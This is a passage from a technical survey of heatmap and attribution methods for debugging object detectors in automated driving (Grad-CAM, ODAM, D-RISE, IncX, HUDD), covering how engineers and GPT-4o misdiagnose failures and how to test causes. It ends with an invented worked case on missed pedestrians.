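Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a gradient method that later detector methods build on. They designed it for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map has high values where the image matches a pattern the network has learned, such as part of a leg or a wheel. The method has five steps:

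1. Run the network and store the score y and the feature maps A¹, A², and so on from a late layer.
2. Work backwards from y to find the gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is how much y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of each feature map. The result, αₖ, is the weight of feature map k.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and replace negative values with zero.
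5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and display it as a heatmap.

In symbols, with i and j for a cell's row and column:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which limits the map to parts of the image that raise the score. The map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the feature maps. In VGG, one of the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues explained, the feature maps were 14 by 14.

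Averaging the gradients works for a classifier, whose score covers the whole image, but it can give misleading heatmaps for a detector, which scores each box separately. Suppose a feature map has four cells in a row, with values (4, 0, 0, 4) because pedestrians stand in the first and last cells. Only the first cell affects the score of the left pedestrian's box, so the gradients of that score are (0.8, 0, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages them to 0.2 and multiplies the feature map by this weight, which gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0.8). The heatmap highlights both pedestrians equally, although the right one did not affect the left one's score.

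The same thing happens with real detectors. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to single detections by YOLOv3, and the maps highlighted all objects of similar categories. An engineer can learn little from such a map about why the detector found one pedestrian but not the one next to her.

### ODAM and maps for single detections

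ODAM, which Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, developed for detectors, keeps a separate weight for every cell:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aᵏ) ∘ Aᵏ)

Here Y is any number the detector predicts for one box, and ∘ means multiplying cell by cell. Φ smooths the gradients by blending each one with its neighbours, because gradients for single cells are noisy. The amount of smoothing depends on the size of the predicted object. Without smoothing, the example with two pedestrians gives (0.8 × 4, 0, 0, 0 × 4), or (3.2, 0, 0, 0), and the right pedestrian disappears from the map.

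Zhao and Chan measured what share of the heat on objects fell on the wrong ones. On COCO, the share was 73% for Grad-CAM and 20% for ODAM when measured using the objects' outlines. They also showed people heatmaps of crowded scenes and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found. Participants chose the correct person for 14% of the Grad-CAM maps and 94% of the ODAM maps. These results show that ODAM's maps identify the right object, but separate tests are needed to determine whether they are also faithful to the detector's computation.

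Y can be any predicted number, so ODAM can produce five maps for one detection, one for the class score and one for each edge of the box. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class maps concentrate on the centre of an object and the edge maps on its extremities. The detector they mainly used, FCOS, predicts how far each edge lies from a central point, so the ordinary map shows what pushed an edge outwards. Engineers can reverse the sign of the gradient to see what pulled it inwards. When the detector misplaced the right edge of two boxes around a surfboard, the maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg and the sea horizon. Engineers can also merge the five maps by taking the highest value at each point, but the merged map doesn't show whether the leg affected the class score or the edge.

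In a crowd, the map for one object can still highlight its neighbours. Zhao and Chan therefore propose a second technique, Odam-Train, which trains the detector so that boxes on the same object have similar maps and boxes on different objects have different ones. This makes the maps cleaner, but they explain the newly trained detector, not the original. Zhao and Chan also report a trade-off between keeping a map on one object and keeping it faithful, since such a map implies that the detector ignores the surroundings. If a detector relies on the zebra crossing under a pedestrian's feet, for example, an engineer would want the map to show that.

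Other methods trace the gradient all the way back to the pixels. The resulting maps are finer but noisier. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps computed for copies of the image, each with small random disturbances added. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied it and other gradient methods to three detectors and found that the maps for the same object differed between detectors. The maps for Faster R-CNN had a sharp checkerboard pattern.

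Gradients are also limited because they measure only the effect of a very small change. Suppose either a pedestrian's head or her legs would be enough for a high score. A slight change to either then makes almost no difference, so a gradient map may assign low values to both, even though the detector would miss her if both were hidden. Methods that hide parts of the image can directly measure the effect of hiding both.

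### D-RISE, step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explained image classifiers by hiding random parts of an image many times and recording the score each time. Parts that tend to be visible when the score is high receive more heat. Two years later, Petsiuk and his co-authors adapted the method to detectors and called it D-RISE. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is a box with a class label.
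2. Create a random mask. In the standard setting, this starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each of which is open with a probability of one half. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft edges between cells, and cut out an area of the image's size at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which blacks out the closed parts, and run the detector.
4. Compare every candidate box with the target and record the highest similarity as the mask's weight.
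5. Repeat with thousands of masks, multiply each mask by its weight and add them up.

In symbols, the heatmap is H = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of mask Mᵢ. The similarity between a candidate and the target is a product of three numbers from 0 to 1:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity is the cosine between the two boxes' lists of class scores, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if no class has a nonzero score in both lists. The objectness term is the candidate's own objectness score, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't compute one. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the three terms so that a candidate counts as similar only if it matches in every respect. For example, a candidate with the right label in the wrong place gets a low weight.

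In an invented example with four masks, the target is a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The image has four parts (her upper body, her legs, the crossing and a parked car), and each mask leaves two of them visible.

| Visible parts | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body, legs | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Upper body, crossing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Legs, parked car | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
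| Crossing, parked car | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

With her legs and the parked car visible, the best candidate scored 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist. The target's scores are 1 and 0, so the class similarity is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.6. Each part of the image then receives the total weight of the masks that left it visible:

- upper body: 0.40 + 0.72 = 1.12
- crossing: 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80
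- legs: 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52
- parked car: 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

The crossing receives more heat than the pedestrian's legs, which suggests that the detector relies on the crossing, but four masks are too few to establish this. The upper body and the parked car never appear together in these masks, so the car's low total may reflect the missing upper body rather than the car itself. Thousands of random masks produce enough combinations to separate such effects. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

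The size of the mask's cells limits how much detail the map can show. In a nuScenes camera frame of 1600 by 900 pixels, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid covers about 100 by 56 pixels. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall can fit inside a single cell, so the map barely separates her head from her feet. Petsiuk and colleagues also used a 30 by 30 grid, but the maps became speckled because smaller cells need more masks.

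Some newer methods change the shape of the masks. Andres and colleagues adapted one that divides the image into segments that follow its visible contents, then hides random segments at several scales. They found it a promising alternative to D-RISE when the number of masks is small. But the developer has to compute new masks for each image, while D-RISE can reuse the same masks for every image of a given size.

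D-RISE also has a weakness with detectors that recognise only one class. Each box then has a single class score, and the cosine between two single positive numbers is always 1, so a candidate with a pedestrian score of 0.02 matches the target's class as well as one with 0.95. If the detector gives no objectness score either, D-RISE can compare the boxes only by their overlap. When Zhao and Chan tested D-RISE on CrowdHuman, whose only class is people, the hottest point of the map fell on the right person in 1.5% of cases, compared with 83% for the right object on COCO.

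The map also combines label and position, so when a mask lowers the similarity, the candidate's label may have changed or its box may have moved. To find out which, an engineer could record the three factors for each mask and build a separate map from each factor.

### Explaining a miss

Since the output contains no box for a missed pedestrian, the developer has to supply a target. There are three options:

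| Target | Question the map addresses | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A correct box that the detector deleted as a duplicate | Why did this box score lower than the one that replaced it? | The boxes before duplicates are removed |
| The low pedestrian score of a well-placed candidate | Which parts of the image raised or lowered this score? | The detector's internal scores |
| The true box, drawn by an annotator | Which parts of the image bring any candidate closer to a correct detection? | A label and the detector's outputs |

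The options for explaining a missed object depend on where the detector lost it. On COCO, Miller and colleagues found that 7% of Faster R-CNN's misses were correct boxes that the detector had deleted as duplicates. The engineer should then explain the scores of both the deleted box and the one that replaced it, because the error is that the wrong box scored higher. In another 70%, the detector had a well-placed candidate but classified it as background or as the wrong object, so the engineer can explain its score for the right class. In 20%, no candidate covered the object well enough, so the true box is the only target that represents the whole object. For RetinaNet, which considers many more candidates, this share was 6%.

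Petsiuk and colleagues argued that only a method like D-RISE can explain a missed object, because a gradient method has no output to start from. Padmanabhan and colleagues later applied gradient methods to missed objects by starting from the candidate closest to the true box. In one of their images, the detector EfficientDet-D0 missed a motorcycle. The closest candidate had a motorcycle score of 0.13, below the cut-off of 0.5, and the map of that score highlighted the fuel tank and the right-hand throttle. This approach needs a candidate near the object, which a detector like Faster R-CNN does not always have.

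The map shows what supported the score of 0.13 but not why the score was so low. It highlights the tank and the throttle, which one would expect a detector to use when it finds a motorcycle. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector lacked sufficient evidence, which only restates the low score. For a similar miss, they suggest that a person hid part of the motorcycle. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the picture, and they would need to test it on an image without the person.

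To find out what held a score down, the engineer needs a map with negative values, which can be made by leaving out the ReLU step or by using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added one at a time to a blank image. If adding a parked car usually lowers the pedestrian score, the car gets a negative value. An exact calculation for 16 regions would need 2¹⁶ = 65,536 detector runs, one for every combination of regions, so practical methods approximate it. *BSED* (2023) gives an example in which YOLOv5s's box for a cat also included reflections from a nearby car. Using the true box as the target, the researchers mapped what helped and what hindered the correct detection. When they masked a few pixels, the detector placed the box accurately. This second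 run is stronger evidence than the map because it shows that changing those pixels removes the error.

*Explain to Fix* (2018) used approximate Shapley values to study objects that SSD, an older one-stage detector, missed. It attributed many of the misses to nearby objects of another class or to background textures the detector had not seen in training. If this holds for road scenes, an engineer studying a missed pedestrian should also look at the parked car beside her.

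D-RISE can also produce a map for an object the detector missed, if the true box is used as the target. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack, and the map highlighted the straps. They take this as a sign that the detector had learned relevant features and probably failed later, for example when it removed duplicates. If the map had highlighted nothing relevant, the detector might never have learned to recognise such an object. But a bright spot can mislead, because display software usually scales the colours to the highest weight. Weights between 0.01 and 0.03 then produce the same picture as weights between 0.3 and 0.9, although in the first case no mask brought the detector close to the right answer. Engineers should therefore report the weights along with the map.

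A developer who sees only the supplier's final detections may also get a blank map for a missed pedestrian. This happens when she scores below the cut-off under every mask and no other reported box overlaps hers, because all the weights are then zero. The blank map might suggest that the detector had no evidence of her, even if it gave her a score of 0.34 against a cut-off of 0.35. The developer could tell these cases apart only if the supplier lowered the cut-off or provided the earlier candidates.

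### Lidar, attention and concepts

D-RISE's approach also works for lidar if the masks remove laser points instead of pixels and the similarity score uses three-dimensional boxes. The main difficulty is that distant objects return few points. If each mask removes half the points, a nearby pedestrian with 400 points keeps about 200 and remains recognisable, while a distant one with six keeps about three. The masks therefore need to remove a smaller share of the points at long range. Removing points also cannot hide empty space, which can itself be evidence about an object's shape.

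Gradient methods also work on lidar detectors, but the detector's grid limits the detail of the attribution map. In Autoware's default lidar detector, whose cells are 0.32 metres wide, a pedestrian covers only a few cells. In a network that combines sensors, the gradients for camera pixels and lidar points have different units, so an engineer cannot compare them directly to decide which sensor mattered more. A simpler test is to hide one sensor's whole input and run the network again.

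Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, combine information from across the image to make each detection, and their attention weights show how much they drew from each position. The detector already computes these weights when it runs, but Padmanabhan and colleagues cite studies that found attention maps to be an unreliable guide to which parts of the input mattered. An attention weight doesn't show whether the information raised or lowered the score, and later layers can discard that information. Engineers can use the other methods instead. Zhao and Chan computed ODAM maps for DETR, and D-RISE works on transformers without modification because it needs only their outputs.

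All these maps show where the evidence was, but not what the detector recognised there. If a map highlights the area around a pedestrian's feet, the detector may have responded to her shoes or to the stripes of the crossing. Concept Relevance Propagation is meant to separate these possibilities. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score and works back to the pixels, dividing the relevance at each layer among the neurons below according to how much they contributed. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below it, their shares of the relevance are 0.4 and 0.2.

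Concept Relevance Propagation traces relevance through one feature map at a time. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of all other feature maps to zero and continues down to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that feature map alone, along with its share of the score. The engineer then looks at the image patches for which that feature map mattered most and decides what they have in common. If they all contain white stripes, the engineer might name the feature map "stripes" and find that it contributed 0.9 to a pedestrian score of 2.0.

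The numbers come from the network, but the engineer chooses the name by interpretation, and a single feature map may respond to several unrelated patterns. The method also needs access to the detector's internals and a propagation rule for each type of layer, so applying it to a new architecture takes more work. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a different method with the same abbreviation, Contrastive Relevance Propagation (CRP), which explains the class and box decisions of SSD.

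### Detector runs and computing time

Computing time determines whether engineers can explain a whole failure group or only a few frames from it. Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and a partial backward pass. ODAM needs one run of the detector and a short backward pass for each number it explains, which Zhao and Chan timed at about 2 milliseconds per prediction. D-RISE needs one run for every mask. With 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes for FCOS.

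The D-RISE time is per image and the ODAM time is per detection, because a single set of D-RISE runs can explain every detection in an image. For one detection, D-RISE's three minutes is 90,000 times as long as ODAM's 2 milliseconds. For an image with 20 detections, ODAM would take about 40 milliseconds, and the ratio falls to 4,500. That difference is still large enough to change how engineers work, since explaining 1,000 Faster R-CNN misses in separate images would take D-RISE about 47 hours and five million detector runs on the same hardware.

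Some white-box methods are slower. SmoothGrad repeats the gradient calculation for every noisy copy of the image and can take up to ten minutes in Padmanabhan and colleagues' software. Black-box methods also save developers the work of adapting them to each new detector.

Some recent methods try to make black-box explanations faster. One trains a second network to predict the map, but that network is also a black box that needs explaining. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) describes a tool called IncX that runs D-RISE on the first frame of a video and then follows each detected object with a tracker. When the object's box moves or grows, IncX moves and enlarges the heatmap by the same amount instead of computing a new one.

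IncX also looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object again. It keeps only the pixels with the highest heatmap values, blacks out the rest of the image and runs the detector. If the detector still finds the object, IncX keeps fewer pixels on the next run, and if not, it keeps more. Each run halves the range of heat levels left to search, so 64 levels take about six runs. The result is more reliable than the moved heatmap itself, because the detector found the object from those pixels alone.

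Calderón-Peña and colleagues compared IncX with D-RISE on four driving datasets and three detectors. They used 1,000 masks, and their times appear to be per frame. These are the times for two of the datasets, in seconds:

| Dataset | Detector | D-RISE | IncX | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 170.6 | 1.1 | 161 times |
| BDD100K | RT-DETR | 130.3 | 2.5 | 51 times |
| BDD100K | YOLO | 44.8 | 1.2 | 37 times |
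| nuScenes | Faster R-CNN | 203.6 | 23.3 | 9 times |
| nuScenes | RT-DETR | 225.7 | 38.8 | 6 times |
| nuScenes | YOLO | 95.5 | 14.4 | 7 times |

They describe IncX as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases, but it was at least 100 times faster in only one of the 12 combinations they tested. They also call it suitable for real-time use, but a nuScenes camera takes a frame every 0.08 seconds, and even IncX's fastest time, 1.1 seconds, is more than ten times too slow to explain every frame. Their baseline, D-RISE, also seems slow. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, it took as long with 1,000 masks as Petsiuk and colleagues' runs did with 5,000 on an older processor. The images and software differed, so this comparison is rough.

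The moved heatmaps resembled freshly computed ones, with average correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. But Calderón-Peña and colleagues used masks of only 4 by 4 cells, with each cell covering 400 by 225 pixels of a nuScenes frame. Maps this blurred can correlate well even if their details differ. The small sets of pixels agreed less well, with average overlaps between 0.33 and 0.71 on the same scale as IoU.

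IncX assumes that an object keeps its shape, does not rotate and stays in full view, and that the detector keeps using the same parts of it. These assumptions fail when a car turns across a junction or a pedestrian steps behind a parked car. If the detector then stops reporting the pedestrian, IncX has no box to follow and cannot explain the miss.

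## From a heatmap to a cause

To repair a detector, engineers need to know which parts of an image influenced its output, what about those parts led to the error, and whether changing that would remove the error. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) distinguishes between locating a fault, explaining how and why it led to a failure, and repairing it. A heatmap helps with the explanation but rarely provides all of it.

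*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a model that chooses a driving action from a camera image and gives a reason. In one example from a rainy drive, the model predicted a left turn despite an obstacle on the left, even though its heatmap highlighted the obstacle and its stated reason mentioned it. The heatmap suggests that the model didn't overlook the obstacle, but it doesn't explain the wrong turn. In another image, the error appeared to be in the human label, which specified a right turn where snow, a sidewalk and a person left no lane to turn into.

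### Comparing errors with correct detections

Engineers can learn more from many maps than from one. They can work in a cycle:

1. Collect maps for a group of errors and for correct detections under similar conditions.
2. Name the features that each map highlights, such as a headlight or a pedestrian's legs.
3. Compare how often each feature occurs in the two sets.
4. Form a hypothesis about a feature that is much more common among the errors.
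5. Change that feature in the images, run the detector again and count the errors.
6. If most of the errors disappear, change the training data, retrain the detector and test it on fresh drives. If they don't, go back to step 4.

Without maps for correctly detected cars to compare against, a common feature can look like a cause of the misses. If 70% of the maps for missed cars highlight the road surface, and 70% of the maps for detected cars do too, the road surface doesn't explain the misses, though it would seem to if we looked only at the missed cars.

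Kolb (2025) automated the first three steps in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, a master's thesis at TU Darmstadt and a Fraunhofer institute, with an adviser from Porsche. Kolb tried two designs. The first computes maps directly from the detector. Gemini, Google's language model, then names the highlighted features, and software counts them and sorts them into a hierarchy. The second trains another network, the meta-model, to imitate the detector's pattern of errors, and computes the maps from that network instead.

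A map of a missed pedestrian's score mainly shows what evidence the detector had for her. The meta-model predicts the detector's errors, so a map of its prediction might show what made a miss likely. But Kolb had too few examples of each error type to train it well, and it memorised the training data without learning the causes of the errors. Even a well-trained meta-model would have shown only what predicts the detector's errors, which may not be what causes them.

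Kolb tested the designs on five error types. The direct design also worked with small samples, although its feature counts became more reliable as the number of errors grew, as expected from sampling. If a feature appears in 40% of maps, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 maps and 7 points with 200. The comparison with correct detections identified features that were significantly more or less common among the errors. Kolb then examined the features for one error type by hand, as an example, and found a concrete cause. The maps had narrowed the search, but finding out whether and how the features caused the errors took further analysis. Since Kolb followed up only one of the five types, the result does not show how often the method leads to a cause.

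The counts also depend on Gemini naming the features correctly. Engineers could check this by asking people to name the features in a random sample of maps, without telling them which maps came from errors.

Kolb describes counting highlighted features as new, to the best of his knowledge. But Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, had used a similar method called SECA with an image classifier. In SECA, crowd workers describe the maps, and software calculates how often the classifier used each feature and how often it was right when it did. If a bird classifier used a cactus in 20 of 100 images and was right in five of those 20, the cactus's success rate is 25%.

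### Grouping errors by their heatmaps

Engineers can also use heatmaps to form the groups of errors. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), working with IEE, a supplier of sensing systems for cars, developed a method for this called HUDD. Their main example is a network that classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions, so it monitors the driver, not the road.

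HUDD starts with the images that the network got wrong. For each one, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score every neuron in the network's internal layers. Fahmy and colleagues chose internal layers because these ignore details such as the background. HUDD scales the scores to a common range and calculates the distance between every pair of heatmaps:

distance(a, b) = √Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three images have the heatmaps (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The first two are 0.14 apart, while the first and third are 1.13 apart, so HUDD would group the first two. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the variation within clusters when combined. It stops merging at the point where having more clusters would barely make them tighter. HUDD does this for every layer, then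 keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and decide what they have in common. Five clusters from the gaze network pointed to four different problems:

| What the images share | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil barely visible because of an unlikely face position | The simulator that generated the images produces such positions | Improve the simulator |
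| Pupil barely visible because the eye is closed | The network has no class for closed eyes | Add a class |
| Gaze close to the boundary between two directions (two clusters) | The training set has too few borderline images | Retrain on more of them |
| Eye looking at the middle centre | The network has no class for this direction | Add a class |

Sorting the errors by the network's incorrect label would have mixed up some of these problems. The network labelled some middle-centre gazes "top centre" and others "top left", although the cause was the same. It also labelled some borderline gazes "top centre", but for a different reason.

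HUDD also selects images for retraining. It takes a large set of new, unlabelled images and assigns each to the cluster that contains the most similar error. To avoid filling the clusters with images that the network handles well, it limits how many it takes for each one:

number of images = test set size × s × (1 − accuracy) × cluster's share of the errors

Here s reflects the labelling budget, which Fahmy and colleagues set to 0.3. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 90% and a cluster that holds 20% of the errors, HUDD selects 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 60 images. Engineers label only these images. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters so that rare problems count as much as common ones in retraining.

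Across six networks, HUDD improved accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points and outperformed the baseline methods. This is evidence that it selects useful training images. The improvement doesn't confirm the engineers' interpretation of a cluster, because HUDD selects images by their heatmaps, not by the engineers' descriptions. Fahmy and colleagues report that HUDD found all the distinct root causes, but they tested only whether the images in a cluster shared features that were plausible causes. HUDD also compares errors only with other errors, so a cluster of dark images would seem to show that darkness causes errors even if the network handled most dark images correctly.

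Later work makes the clusters easier to test. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes SEDE, which expresses each cluster as limits on the simulator's settings, such as a range of head angles. Engineers can then generate new images within those limits and count the errors. The thesis also covers SAFE, which groups errors without heatmaps, using features from a network trained for other tasks. When Fahmy compared many ways of clustering on deliberately created failures, the best one for rare failures used features from VGG16, a general image classifier, so engineers may not need explanations to group errors.

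Once engineers know what each group means, they can use the groups in a safety analysis. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) recommends treating each group as a situation in which the network is likely to fail, estimating how often it occurs and how dangerous it is, and identifying what would reduce the risk.

### How developers misread explanations

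Better tools can make evidence easier to collect and compare. Wang and colleagues built a display for detector failures that shows the network's features as density maps and projects them onto objects. Developers can filter by object class, detection result and location, for example to compare missed and detected pedestrians at the same junction.

Developers can still reach the wrong diagnosis. Balayn and colleagues at Delft University of Technology could check for this because they had planted the faults. They trained a classifier to recognise ten bird species and manipulated its training images. For example, every training image of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training image did. They then gave 18 machine-learning practitioners heatmaps, SECA's feature lists and a search tool, and an hour each to decide whether the classifier was ready for use.

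Two-thirds of the participants found bugs. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. These figures probably overstate what people would find alone, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with each participant. The researchers also left out of their plots three experienced participants who had each found fewer than two bugs and did not want to look for bugs in the model's features. No comparison group worked without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

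The participants' mistakes are more informative for anyone debugging a detector. Some assumed that the highlighted features must be right in correctly classified images and wrong in misclassified ones. Others formed a hypothesis from very few images and proposed a repair without checking it. One decided the classifier relied too much on colour, looked at more species, and took what they saw as confirmation without working out which colours or species were affected.

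Participants also tended to overlook cases where the classifier was right for the wrong reason, because they started from its visible errors. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings would perform well at crossings, and engineers who examined only its misses might not see how much it depended on them. Participants also had difficulty with rare errors, such as when the classifier mistook a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker. Only two suggested a plausible reason, because the others had no similar errors to compare it with.

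Only half of the participants used the search tool to test their ideas. They could use it to compare images with and without a cactus, but they couldn't remove the cactus from an image. Such a comparison can mislead, because images without cacti may also differ in lighting or in the bird's pose.

### Asking a language model for the cause

People have limited time to inspect failures, so some researchers have used language models to do it. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to look for the causes of collisions. The system is designed for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data, so the failures are planned paths that would hit something, not detection errors. GPT-4o receives six camera views with the planned path drawn on them. It first classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather and gives a confidence score.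 If the score is above 0.8, it describes the cause in more detail.

Ma and colleagues checked these answers against expert opinion on 27 collisions. The experts wrote ten possible reasons for each collision and voted for the best three. Ma and colleagues then measured how far GPT-4o's descriptions were from the experts' in meaning. The average distance was 3.49 with the two-step procedure and 4.72 with a single question, so the two-step answers were closer to the experts' opinions. However, the three categories came from the same 27 collisions, and Ma and colleagues did not change a suspected cause to see whether the collision still happened.

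One of their examples shows why agreement with experts is not enough. In a rainy scene, the experts and both versions of GPT-4o gave a slippery road as the cause of the collision, with one answer citing a loss of tyre grip. But Ma and colleagues defined a collision by comparing the planned path with the positions of other objects. That calculation does not include tyre grip, so a loss of grip cannot explain why the path led to a collision.

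In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o images of cars overlaid with Grad-CAM heatmaps and asked what might have misled the detector. They withheld the detector's output so that GPT-4o would not tailor its explanation to it. The researchers graded the captions by hand and found that they described the image and heatmap accurately for 99% of 123 car images. But when the detector had made no error, GPT-4o usually suggested one anyway, so its true negative rate was only 17%. The detector misclassified none of the real (not generated) car images, but GPT-4o suggested a misclassification in all but one.

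An engineer who showed GPT-4o only images with errors might not notice this problem, since a model that always reports an error would always be right on those images. Including correct detections would reveal it. Engineers can also check whether the explanation depends on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) proposes a test of this for models that process both images and text. The model makes a yes-or-no decision about a driving scene and describes the visual evidence for it, once with the image and once without. If it mentions a wet road both times, that detail did not come from the image. An engineer could also swap the heatmap for one from another image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

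### Changing the image

Engineers can test a proposed cause by changing the image. Zarei and colleagues separated a car from its background, kept the car's pixels fixed, and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to generate a new background from a description such as fog or snow. The generator starts with random noise and gradually turns it into an image. At each step, they adjusted the process to increase the detector's error.

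The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images by missing the car, misclassifying it or reporting objects that were not there. This percentage does not estimate how often the detector would fail on the road, because the images were generated in a search for failures. The car stayed the same, but the backgrounds changed in many ways at once. Some contained odd road markings or unnatural objects, so an error in a foggy image might not be due to the fog.

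Zarei and colleagues also found from the heatmaps that the detector's focus had shifted to the road in 67% of the images with missed cars. They do not give the same percentage for cars the detector found, so we cannot conclude from this that a focus on the road leads to misses.

Smaller changes provide clearer evidence. In one image where the detector failed, they changed the car's colour to red or blue, and in another they changed the season to winter. The detector still failed each time, which suggests that the original colour and season were not necessary for those failures. They propose future work that uses such edits to test suspected causes.

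An edit can also affect the detector by leaving unnatural edges or textures. Engineers can estimate this effect by making a similar-sized edit to a part of the image they don't suspect. If the detector finds the pedestrian equally often after both edits, removing the suspected feature had no more effect than editing the other part.

### What an improvement after retraining can prove

In *Enhancing the Fairness and Performance of Edge Cameras with Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) debugged a detector for security cameras. The detector reported too few people in 855 of 1,000 images from its training set. D-RISE maps highlighted whole bodies, so they suspected that the detector struggled when only a person's head was visible. They then looked for possible causes in the training data and found labelled boxes that extended beyond the edge of the image, including seven of the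 eight boxes in one image.

The researchers considered adding images of partly hidden people, blurring bodies, padding the images and trimming the boxes. They chose trimming and trained the detector for ten more rounds. The number of images with too few detections fell from 855 to 834, and the number with every person correctly located rose from 108 to 133. They report no version trained for ten more rounds on the untrimmed boxes, so the extra training alone might explain the change. They also measured the improvement on training images. They found the faulty boxes by checking the coordinates, not from the maps.

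*CorrectAD* used a stronger comparison. Its software turned GPT-4o's diagnoses into descriptions of the training data needed, found similar scenes and generated new videos based on their layouts. After retraining with these videos, one planner's average collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. It stayed at 0.31% after retraining with videos generated without the diagnoses. The diagnoses therefore helped select useful training data. But a diagnosis that got the cause wrong may still have helped by leading to scenes that resembled the failure. Ma and colleagues could have tested this by using descriptions of the failed scenes that did not mention a cause.

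Ma and colleagues report that *CorrectAD* corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, but in their case study failures fell from 22 to 14, a 36% reduction. They do not show how they calculated 62.5%. That figure happens to equal 10/16, the share of failures from the second round of retraining that remained after the third. Each round also introduced new failures, including four in the third, so engineers need to retest cases that used to work.

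### An invented case, from error to retraining

In this invented case, a fleet's camera detector misses, at night, 30% of pedestrians beside parked cars and 10% of other pedestrians. Engineers have confirmed the difference on new drives. They select 120 misses for which the detector had a well-placed candidate box, and compute maps of what raised or lowered its pedestrian score. They do the same for 120 correct detections, matched for distance, lighting and how much of the person is visible. Two colleagues then name the highlighted features without knowing which images are misses.

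Of the 40 features the engineers compared, the parked car's lit tail lights stand out. They lowered the pedestrian score in 66 of the misses but only 30 of the correct detections, a difference too large to put down to chance even with 40 comparisons. The engineers' first hypothesis is that glare from the lights causes the misses.

To test this, they edit the lights and their glow out of the 66 images. The pedestrian score typically rises from 0.12 to 0.15, still below the cut-off of 0.35, and the detector finds only four of the 66 pedestrians. After an equally large edit to another part of the car, it finds three. The lights did lower the score, as the map indicated, but by far too little to cause the misses.

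The engineers look at the images again and notice that many of the missed pedestrians are leaning into a car, so they count both features:

| | Misses | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning, lights on | 48 | 5 |
| Leaning, lights off | 10 | 3 |
| Upright, lights on | 18 | 25 |
| Upright, lights off | 44 | 87 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Drivers often leave their lights on while they lean in to unload the car, which is why the lights were so common among the misses. Among upright pedestrians, the lights were on in 29% of the misses and 22% of the correct detections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaning pedestrians accounted for 58 misses and only 8 correct detections.

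The second hypothesis is that the detector has not learned to recognise people who are leaning over. The engineers replace the leaning person in each of the 58 misses with an upright person of similar visible size, and the detector now detects 45 of the 58. When they insert a different leaning person instead, it detects only six, so the editing itself explains little of the improvement. They then check the training set, where only 150 of the 60,000 pedestrians are leaning.

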